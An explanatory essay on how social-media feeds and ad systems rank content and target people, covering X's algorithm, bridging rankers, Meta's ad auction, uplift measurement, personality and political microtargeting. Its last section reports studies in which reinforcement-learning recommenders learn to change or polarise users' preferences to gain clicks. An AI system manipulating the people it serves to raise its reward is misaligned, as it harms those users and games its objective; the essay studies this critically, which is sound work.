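Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about 19 personal values, such as humility, tolerance and hedonism, then compared the posts in each user's "Following" and "For You" feeds. Posts from followed accounts matched the user's values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026).

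Replies seem to be the main reason for the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with but often replied to things they didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from more common actions. The mismatch was larger for Democrats. Epstein said this could be because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats are more ready to argue with it. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the weight on replies caused the mismatch, but the explanation fits the formula and the behaviour the researchers recorded.

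Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, accepted much of this diagnosis but said the feed had changed. He wrote in August 2026 that angry replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, so in July the company had given the reply prediction "a 15x boost" for friends' posts. He said this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

The change in the published code is smaller than Bier's figure suggests. For original posts by people who follow each other, X adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5. The total is four times the normal weight, so he may have been referring to the number added. If the owner of the new bicycle and the user follow each other, the photo's score rises from 0.10 to 0.25. That puts it back above the stranger's insult, which scores 0.16 after the discount for posts from strangers. The change doesn't lower the insult's score, though, so the insult would still rank above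 a calmer post from another stranger. X hasn't released the data behind the claimed reduction in ragebait.

X has kept adjusting the formula. In July it began prioritizing replies from people the user follows, according to Moon (2026) in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. By around the end of November, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, according to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. X had also begun to label posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer count towards the ranking of a post that has it. Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was active, because one of the switches that control it isn't in the public code. If the rule is active, X has started to distinguish between kinds of reply, which the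 simple formula can't do.

### Asking people what they want

A platform can also add people's stated preferences to the sum. It asks some users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and gives that prediction its own weight. YouTube's Cristos Goodrow described a system like this in 2021, in which some viewers rate videos from one to five stars and a model predicts how other viewers would rate them.

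The main obstacle is that few people fill in surveys. Milli and colleagues note that engagement therefore remains the main target on real platforms. X's August code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey. Researchers have proposed ways to do more with few answers, such as counting a signal like lingering only to the extent that it predicts what people say they value. Another proposal is to learn from whether people return to the platform, on the theory that returning is a more considered choice than clicking. That seems less promising to the extent that people return out of habit.

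Some researchers have let users set the weights. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values they wanted their feed to emphasise. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post, and the system reordered the feed to match. The new order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based order, and the paper concludes that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. This is plausible, but a feed ranked by values alone doesn't account for whether a post is funny, timely or about a subject the user cares about, so some lack of correlation would be expected even if the original ranking served users well.

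Controls on individual posts may also fail to capture what people want from a feed. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished clearly between posts that attract engagement and posts that deserve priority. They judged their feeds as a whole, weighing trustworthiness against relevance and looking for a balance of perspectives. People can't use a "not interested" button to ask for more variety. The study recommends controls for the entire feed that make these trade-offs visible and encourage people to think about them.

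Letting users set a feed's values carries the same risk as the stated-preference feed in the Twitter audit, because people could choose to see only what they already agree with. Epstein told 404 Media that he found this frightening, though he suspected, without data, that many people would ask for diverse views if they stopped to think about it.

### Ranking for less hostility

An algorithm can instead favour posts that people on both sides of a political divide find worthwhile, an approach researchers call bridging. The largest field test so far is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). It used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. Each time a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the first 30 to 50 items to the researchers'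 server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared.

The analysis covered 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' normal ranking. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of five new rankers, two they chose themselves and three they selected through a competition. The main outcome was affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other.

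| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Recommended posts in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
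| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model judged both Democrats and Republicans would value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

Taken together, the five rankers reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD, enough to move a person from the middle of the control group to about the 49th percentile. The gap in warmth between the two sides shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term trend in the United States, where the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the drop equals roughly two and a half years of growth.

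The result is encouraging but fragile. The researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes, and the effect on polarisation passed only the usual 5% threshold for significance, which one result in twenty would pass by chance if the rankers had no effect. But they had chosen the measure in advance, all five estimates were in the same direction, and two earlier experiments had found effects of similar size. The differences between the rankers are too small, compared with the uncertainty, to tell which is best. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the idea of favouring posts both sides approve of, had no clear effect by itself. It relied on a language model's prediction of what Democrats and Republicans would value, and real approval from both sides might give a different result.

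The rankers also led participants to report slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. News can be upsetting, and both rankers may have displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. The experiment found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Even people who received extra news didn't know significantly more about current affairs.

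The time people spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes, about 19 seconds, on X. Every ranker except Diverse Approval appeared to increase time on X. Stray and colleagues infer that platforms haven't necessarily found the best available compromise between profit and social benefit, and that they can make a feed less hostile without necessarily losing users' attention. The effect on X supports this for time spent on desktop computers but leaves the effect on revenue uncertain, because revenue also depends on how people respond to advertisements.

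The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their reading, and it changed nothing for the people who write the posts. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, partly because politicians and journalists would have a reason to post differently. Facebook's experience after 2018 suggests that publishers respond to changes in a ranking formula. Only a platform-wide trial could establish whether they would become more constructive as readily as they became more outraged.

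## Choosing whom to target with an advertisement

Several advertisers often want to reach the same person at the same moment, so an advertising system has to weigh how much each one offers to pay as well as the person's likely response. Meta does this by running an auction each time it has room to show someone an advertisement.

### How the auction works

An advertiser first chooses a goal, such as views, clicks, app installs or purchases, and decides how much a result is worth. The goal affects who sees the advertisement. In an example from Meta's *Bidding overview*, an app's maker can spend about $10 to reach 1,000 people a day or $10 for each install. If it chooses installs, Meta looks for people who are likely to install the app. Many advertisers set only a budget, and Meta's software chooses each bid.

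Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses to compare advertisements:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the probability, predicted by the models described earlier, that this person will do what the advertiser wants. According to Instagram, the quality score reflects factors such as how often people hide the advertisement and whether its language is sensationalised. The advertisement with the highest total value wins.

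In this invented auction, three advertisers compete for one person's attention:

| Advertisement | Goal | Bid | Probability | Bid × probability | Quality score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | Purchase | $20 | 0.5% | $0.10 | $0.03 | $0.13 |
| Sofa | Purchase | $100 | 0.05% | $0.05 | $0.03 | $0.08 |
| Celebrity quiz | Click | $3 | 4% | $0.12 | $0 | $0.12 |

The sofa shop bids five times as much as the shoe shop and still comes last, because this person probably isn't looking for a sofa. The quiz would have won on bid and probability alone, but its poor quality score puts it second. If the next person has spent the week looking at sofas, her probability of buying one might be 0.3%, and the sofa shop would win easily.

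Advertisers can't see any of this calculation. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms, including the bid. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) explains that the software sets the bid according to the advertiser's budget and bidding strategy.

### Who picks the audience

Advertisers can still describe the people they want to reach by age, location or interests, or upload a list of customers. But Meta increasingly treats these descriptions as suggestions. A setting called Advantage+ audience lets its software look for people outside the group the advertiser chose. Mahon (2025) announced in *Marketing API* that Meta would turn the setting on by default for new sets of advertisements created through its programming interface. Advertisers who narrow the audience in certain ways must explicitly accept or refuse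 the setting.

Meta's *Advantage+ audience* lists location, language, minimum age and excluded customers among the firm limits when the setting is on. An advertiser can ask for people aged 25 to 35, but can't set the minimum age limit above 25 or change the maximum from 65. So a 50-year-old who seems likely to buy may see the advertisement.

Meta also chooses who sees an ad within the audience an advertiser has specified, because few advertisers can afford to reach everyone in it. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) explains that the platform selects people to serve both the advertiser's goal and its own, such as keeping users on the platform. The paper cites research by Ali and colleagues showing that Facebook may charge two politicians very different amounts to reach the same people at the same time, depending on whose politics its algorithms predict the audience shares.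 According to *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024), an advertiser who uploads a list of phone numbers and wants to reach a random selection of those people doesn't always get one.

This selection can skew an advertisement's audience even when the advertiser didn't ask for it. Researchers ran pairs of advertisements with identical, neutral targeting and found that Facebook delivered them to audiences that differed by gender and race. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta began to correct for this in housing advertisements by adjusting its bids. If men account for half of the eligible audience's views but only 40% of an advertisement's views, the system can bid more to reach men. Imana and colleagues found that the correction made audiences more balanced but raised the cost of reaching each person.

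### Likely buyers and persuadable people

Someone with a high estimated action rate can have low uplift. Suppose person A has a 20% chance of buying a product if she doesn't see the advertisement and 21% if she does. Person B's chance rises from 2% to 6%. The table shows what happens if the advertiser pays $100 to reach 1,000 people like A or 1,000 people like B.

| | People like A | People like B |
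|---|---|---|
| Purchases without the advertisement | 200 | 20 |
| Purchases with the advertisement | 210 | 60 |
| Purchases it caused | 10 | 40 |
| Cost per purchase | $0.48 | $1.67 |
| Cost per purchase it caused | $10.00 | $2.50 |

A system that predicts purchases would choose A, whose chance of buying is 21%, compared with 6% for B. But one that estimates uplift would choose B, because the advertisement raises B's chance by four percentage points and A's by only one. An ordinary sales report would make A look like the better target, so the advertiser may never notice the mistake.

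But unlikely buyers aren't always the most persuadable. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied an experiment with more than 53,000 community college students in New York, some of whom received reminders to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then compared ways of choosing which students to remind if the colleges could contact only half of them. Choosing those least likely to apply worked very badly. Starting with students who had a middling chance of applying worked best, and achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

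This pattern fits well with a simple model in which a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same factor, where the odds are the probability of applying divided by the probability of not applying. If the factor is 1.3, a student with a 5% chance of applying rises to 6.4%, one with a 95% chance rises to 96.1%, and one with a 50% chance gains the most of the three, rising to 56.5%.

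Few people have close to a 50% chance of buying an advertised product. If advertisements worked the same way as the reminders, the likeliest buyers would usually be the most persuadable, and prediction and uplift would often pick the same people. But the two methods sometimes pick different people. Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Eva Ascarza in which a company's efforts to keep its customers worked considerably better when it chose those its offer was most likely to influence than when it chose those most likely to leave.

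### Measuring uplift with a holdout group

The formula for uplift among people with characteristics x is:

uplift(x) = P(buys if shown the advertisement, given x) − P(buys if not shown it, given x)

Nobody can both see and not see the same advertisement, so a company has to estimate the two probabilities from different people. Meta does this with an experiment called a Lift test. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta randomly puts some users in a holdout group that cannot see the campaign. The auction runs normally for everyone, but if the campaign wins for someone in the holdout group, Meta removes its advertisement just before display and shows the runner-up. Meta then compares purchases across the two whole groups, including people the campaign would never have reached.

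Suppose each group has a million people, and 10,500 people in the test group buy compared with 10,000 in the holdout group. The campaign caused about 500 purchases. If 760,000 people in the test group saw the ad, it raised their chance of buying by an average of 0.066 percentage points. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 140 purchases between groups of this size, so a difference of 500 is convincing evidence that the campaign had an effect. With 100,000 people in each group, the same campaign would cause about 50 extra purchases, and the typical difference due to chance would be about 45. A small advertiser may therefore be unable to tell whether its campaign works.

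Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, checked 3,204 Lift tests and found that the test and holdout groups were well matched. Their averages differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations in only 0.16% of comparisons.

The effects are usually modest. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 large experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median increase was 29% for page views, 18% for items added to a shopping cart and 5% for purchases. So for every 105 purchases by people who saw a typical campaign, about 100 would have happened anyway, though the extra five can still make the campaign profitable.

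The researchers also tried to estimate these effects without the holdout groups, by comparing people who had seen each campaign with similar people who hadn't. They used two sophisticated statistical methods and more than 5,000 facts about each user. The true median increase in purchases was 5%, but the better method estimated it at 24% and the other at 64%. Facebook had shown the advertisements to people it expected to buy, and the data weren't enough to correct for that. An earlier analysis of 15 experiments, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava's *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2023), found that estimates of this kind were wrong by a factor of three in half the cases.

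Many advertisers don't use holdout groups, partly because withholding advertisements can reduce sales. They often count the purchases that people make within seven days of clicking an advertisement. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023), this count explained only 19% of the variation between campaigns in how many extra conversions each dollar bought. A model trained on past experiments explained 88%. Amazon uses a version of this model and Meta has developed a similar one, so some advertisers can now get a much better estimate of uplift without running their own experiment. But the model estimates the effect of a whole campaign, so it can't identify people like B.

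### Advertisements matched to personality

If different people respond to different arguments, a company could increase uplift by changing the message as well as the audience. The best-known test of this idea is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Two of the researchers, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, had earlier shown that Facebook likes can predict personality.

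Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used likes as a substitute. They found pages especially popular with introverts, such as the one for the television series *Stargate*, and others popular with extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh". In the first experiment, they advertised a British beauty retailer to women linked to one of these likes. They showed each audience some advertisements meant for extraverts and some meant for introverts.

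The campaign reached 3.1 million people, of whom 390 bought something. People shown an advertisement that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those shown a mismatched one, or about 15 purchases per 100,000 people reached instead of 10. Matching made no difference to how often people clicked.

In a second experiment, the researchers advertised a crossword app to people with high or low openness to experience, a preference for novelty over convention. Matching the advertisement to people's openness made them 1.31 times as likely to install the app, but the benefit came entirely from people with low openness. Of these, 0.96% installed it after a matching advertisement, compared with 0.41% after a mismatched one. Among people with high openness, the matching advertisement did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment,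 the researchers promoted a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience. An advertisement with the words "Hard day?" and a suggestion to wind down with a puzzle had an install rate of 0.37%, compared with 0.32% for the company's usual call to intense action. That experiment had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the gentler wording may have done better partly because it appeals to people in general.

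Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the researchers hadn't randomly decided who saw which advertisement. The researchers had chosen the audiences, but Facebook's algorithms then looked for the people most likely to respond within each one. The matching advertisements could therefore have produced more sales because they reached people who were more likely to buy, even if matching the message to the audience had no effect.

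Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's algorithms were highly unlikely to explain their results. The first experiment supports them, because each advertisement sold more to the audience it was meant for. If one advertisement had simply reached better customers, it should have sold more to both audiences. The results also held when the researchers took age into account. But Facebook could still have produced this pattern of sales, because it searches separately for each combination of advertisement and audience. For example, it might have found keen beauty shoppers among the extraverts more easily with the extraverted advertisement.

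Later evidence from Meta supports the objection in general, though it can't show what happened in 2017. Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign without a holdout group. The audiences for the two versions differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations in 22% of comparisons. Some of the differences were in the embeddings Meta uses to choose advertisements, so adjusting for age and gender wouldn't necessarily remove them.

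Delivery could be uneven. In the crossword campaign, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people with low openness, and the mismatched one reached 8,926. This difference makes it harder to assume that the two groups were alike, though it doesn't prove that they contained different kinds of people, and the budgets may have differed.

Personality matching may have worked, but these experiments don't establish how much of the effect came from the messages. They also lacked a group that saw no advertisement, so the 54% increase in sales compares two kinds of advertisement and doesn't estimate uplift. A stronger test would give each version its own holdout group.

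### Cambridge Analytica

The British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica made personality targeting famous. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used an app with a personality test to collect Facebook data for the firm. About 270,000 people used the app, and Facebook's rules at the time also let it collect information about their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan used the test results to train a model that predicted the personalities of people who had not taken the test.

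Cambridge Analytica's method resembled Kosinski's, but Kosinski never worked for the firm, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that the firm had deceived users of an app by telling them it wouldn't collect their names or other identifying information.

The firm claimed that it had 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults and could use personality profiles to persuade voters. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which examined the firm's computers and documents, reported in 2020 that the 5,000 figure may have been an exaggeration. It found that the firm mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology, and that some of the firm's staff doubted what it was telling clients.

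The firm worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then for Donald Trump's in 2016. Its executives told The New York Times in 2017 that they hadn't used personality profiles for Trump. The Information Commissioner found no evidence that the firm had worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries involving data from the UK Independence Party, though many accounts link it to the referendum. For example, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) says the firm "reportedly" targeted British voters.

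Cambridge Analytica misused a great deal of personal data, but nobody has shown that it changed an election. Its predictions of personality would have been rough, as Kosinski's were.

### Political advertisements

Microtargeting means choosing different messages for different groups according to data about them. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) ran the most useful test of its value in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They first showed people various political advertisements and measured how much each one changed their views. A machine-learning model then used these results to choose an advertisement for each new person. The researchers compared this with showing everyone the advertisement that had worked best on average, and with choosing one at random.

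When all the advertisements were about the same policy, microtargeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives, though the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies studied. Using more than one fact about each person brought no clear improvement, which suggests that a campaign could get most of the benefit from a single fact such as party membership. The advantage was smaller when the model also chose the policy. The absolute gain may also be small, since a single political advertisement usually changes people's views only slightly.

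Personality matching has had some success with political messages too. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) and later experiments by Carrella and colleagues, British participants rated real or adapted political advertisements in a Facebook format. Across three studies, Carrella and colleagues showed the text of real advertisements to 1,767 people with particularly high or low openness to experience. Participants found the advertisements that suited their personality more persuasive. A pop-up warning that the advertisement seemed to be tailored to them made no meaningful difference, although the studies were large enough that they would very probably have detected even a 5% reduction.

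This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that labels will protect voters, but the participants only rated how persuasive they found each advertisement. Nobody measured whether they changed their minds or their votes. The 2024 paper defends such ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which they had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, which leaves most of the variation in attitudes and intentions unexplained.

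Field experiments have found much less. Before the 2020 US presidential election, a progressive organisation spent $8.9 million over eight months on online advertisements against Trump and for Joe Biden. The campaign involved 2 million voters in five closely contested states, and Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied it by randomly withholding the advertisements from some of them. Average turnout didn't change. Turnout appeared to rise by 0.4 percentage points among Biden-leaning voters and fall by 0.3 points among Trump-leaning voters, but the difference between these effects was barely statistically significant. If it's real, it could matter in a very close state, but it is small for such a long and expensive campaign.

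Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to remove political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The experiment covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Their paper, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), reports that removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge, polarisation or donations.

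One reason may be that most of the presidential campaigns' advertisements were aimed at their own supporters, often to ask for money. The experiment also removed both sides' advertisements at once, so any effects on opinions of the candidates may have partly cancelled out. It doesn't show what would happen if one campaign stopped advertising while its opponent continued, and it doesn't rule out an advertisement that strongly affects a small group. But its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that microtargeted advertisements were changing large numbers of votes.

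### Targeting people when they feel insecure

Unlike personality, which changes slowly, a person's mood can change within an hour. An advertiser that knew when someone felt worthless could offer them a product when their judgement was weakest. This would fit the working definition of manipulation much better than showing a quiet person an understated advertisement.

In May 2017 The Australian reported on a leaked document by two executives at Facebook's Australian office. According to the newspaper, the executives told advertisers that Facebook could work out from posts, photos and other activity when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" or like a "failure". The document covered 6.4 million high-school students, university students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand, some as young as 14.

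Facebook called the report misleading. It said that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state, that the research used anonymous, aggregated data and that nobody had used it to target advertisements. It added that the research hadn't gone through the company's normal review.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, disputed this when she testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She said the company identified when teenagers aged 13 to 17 felt worthless or helpless and told advertisers. When a girl deleted a selfie, for example, an advertiser could take it as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Meta said her testimony was "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

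The document is good evidence that people at Facebook thought advertisers would want to know about young people's insecurity. Wynn-Williams worked at the company at the time, so her account deserves weight, but neither she nor the newspaper published delivery records showing whether advertisements reached teenagers because of their mood. No public experiment shows whether such targeting would increase sales.

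Facebook's 2017 denial was also incomplete, because it covered only the tools available to advertisers. A prediction model could learn to favour beauty advertisements just after someone deletes a photo, without any label for insecurity or any request from an advertiser, much as in the earlier example of people with a gambling problem.

In January 2023, Meta said it would stop using what teenagers did in its apps to choose their advertisements, and would use only their age and location. If it has done so, that should largely close the gap for teenagers whose age it knows. The restriction doesn't apply to adults.

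## How optimising for long-term use can reward changing the user

The systems described so far select items to suit people's existing tastes, but a system that serves the same person for months can also raise its score by changing what she likes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned of this in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) summarises his concern that a system trained to maximise engagement over time may learn to choose items for their effect on the user's later interests and beliefs, as well as for their immediate appeal.

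Optimising for long-term use can reward changing the user because people's preferences respond to what they see, and some preferences produce more engagement than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why engagement differs. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and a person with a strong taste may engage more than a person with a mild one. A system that learns by trial and error will then tend to favour items that move people towards the tastes that produce more engagement. This can happen even if no engineer intends it and the system has no concept of a person or a preference.

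### Two ways to reduce an error

Machine learning usually starts from the assumption that a model's predictions don't affect the data. That is reasonable for a weather forecast, which doesn't change the weather. A feed's predictions decide what people see, so they affect what people do next. Researchers call this performative prediction. If D(θ) is the behaviour of people served by a model with settings θ, then

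error(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ)

The settings appear twice, once in the model and once in the data. When engineers replace θ with a new model θ′, the change in error therefore has two parts:

change = [loss of θ′ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(θ)] + [loss of θ′ on D(θ′) − loss of θ′ on D(θ)]

The first bracket is the gain or loss from predicting the same behaviour with a different model. The second is the gain or loss from people behaving differently under the new model. A company that measures only its prediction error observes the sum of the two.

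Suppose a person clicks on half the cycling posts she sees, but a model predicts she will click on 30%. The model's average log loss, the measure used to train advertising models, is 0.78. Correcting the prediction to 50% cuts the loss to 0.69, and no model can do better without information that distinguishes one cycling post from another. But if she becomes keener on cycling and clicks on 80% of the posts, a model that predicts 80% has a loss of 0.50.

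The loss would also be 0.50 if she got bored with cycling and clicked on 20%. A system judged on accuracy can therefore gain as much from reducing people's interest as from increasing it, provided they become consistent, while a system judged on clicks gains only from increasing it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes a driver brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. It can also happen without anyone's tastes changing. If inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, for example, the readers who remain may be easier to predict.

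Ordinary training fits the model to a batch of past examples and ignores how the model will affect the next batch. Reinforcement learning can optimise for that effect, because it trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of actions. The system's horizon is how far into the future those rewards extend.

### Ten rounds with two topics

In this invented example, the best topic for an app to show depends on its horizon, the number of rounds over which it maximises clicks. The app shows a person one item per round. Her probability of clicking on topic A stays at 0.5. Her probability of clicking on topic S starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 each time the app shows it, up to a maximum of 0.8. If the app always shows S, her click probabilities are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, then 0.8 in every later round.

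| Rounds counted | Expected clicks, always A | Expected clicks, always S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

A system that counts clicks over four rounds gets the most by showing topic A in every round. If it counts clicks over ten rounds, it gets the most by showing topic S in every round, which brings fewer clicks in the first two rounds but more later. No mix of the two topics does better in either case.

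Many systems have no fixed last round. They apply a discount factor, γ, for each round of delay, so a click n rounds away counts γⁿ as much as a click now. If the rounds in this example went on forever, S would overtake A once γ rose above about 0.71.

The system can find the better plan only if it has shown S to some people several times, because S looks worse than A after a single showing. The calculation is the same whether S is conspiracy videos or chamber music, which takes some getting used to. Carroll and colleagues point out that standard engagement measures assign no value to a change in preferences, good or bad.

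### When a short-sighted system acts as if it were planning

Krueger and colleagues tested whether setting a short horizon removes the incentive to change users, starting with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point in the current round but raises it by a full point in the next. A learner that always cooperates scores 0 points per round, and one that always defects scores −0.5. Defecting is still always better for the current round, so a learner that counts only that round should defect.

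Simple learners took the larger immediate reward instead of cooperating with their future selves. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners run side by side and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. The reward for each move hadn't changed, but the copying step favoured learners whose earlier moves had increased their later rewards.

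The incentive also affected behaviour without any copying. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though the researchers set the weight on future rewards to zero. The learner usually repeated its last move, so its experience linked cooperation with the good rounds that earlier cooperation had produced.

The researchers then simulated a news recommender. They assumed that putting an article at the top always increases a user's interest in its topic, and that users come back more often when the top article interests them. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click. With population-based training, the network became accurate faster than with ordinary training, and users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%; below that,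 population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

Krueger and colleagues built the change in interests into the simulation, so the change itself is expected. They found that a different training procedure can increase it while the measure of success stays the same. Part of the change came from the audience, which typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Losing the other users would reduce a real platform's revenue, but it didn't lower the simulated system's score, which measured accuracy.

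### Polarising a user to get more clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied systems designed to optimise for long-term reward. In one example, two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, although Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Recommendations can affect such hidden interests, which affect later clicks, which determine the reward. The system can therefore increase its reward by changing an interest that it has never represented.

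*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* calls this result user tampering. Under its definition, a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation gave each user 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The crucial assumption was that seeing the opposing side's articles strengthens partisans' preference for their own side, raising their chance of clicking on its articles to as much as 75%. They based this assumption on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, which they acknowledge they greatly simplified.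 Nothing else could change a user's views, and users couldn't leave.

Under these rules, the system can gain clicks by polarising people. At her starting click rate, the strong-left user would click on 12 of 30 left-wing articles. At the 75% ceiling, she would click on 12 of 16, so the system can use up to 14 recommendations to make her more partisan without losing clicks.

A Q-learning system with a discount factor of 0.999 learned to polarise users. In the first quarter of the sequence, it mostly showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them. By the second half, these users had become more left-wing, and the system mainly showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it also used the strategy on types of user that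 were not included in its training. It showed centrists, whom the simulated articles couldn't polarise, what they already liked.

The researchers also tried a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the source that had earned the most clicks. It collected a similar reward, and they took this as evidence that a system can do well without tampering. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because about a third of the random recommendations would have come from the opposing side, so the alternative would also have polarised partisans as a side effect.

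### Estimating a shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues asked whether a company could predict changes in users' tastes before releasing a new system. They represented each simulated user's taste as an angle on a circle and started all users near 130 degrees. Following an economic model, they assumed that users drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. They also made users' choices less random near 80 and 270 degrees, so a system could gain by moving users there.

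Carroll and colleagues then scored each system in three ways. The first score, ordinary engagement, measured how well the items a user chose matched her tastes at that moment. The second measured how well the same items matched the tastes she started with, and the third how well they matched the tastes she would have developed with random recommendations. They call this last change in tastes the user's "natural" preference shift. The penalised systems had to do well on all three scores, weighted equally.

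| System | Engagement | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by pushing users strongly towards one spot on the circle. The items users ended up choosing were worth nothing to them when judged by their original tastes. The short-horizon system moved users in the same direction, but less far.

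The penalty prevented the most extreme shifts. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but in the long-horizon system engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. A company would be unlikely to accept a drop of that size voluntarily.

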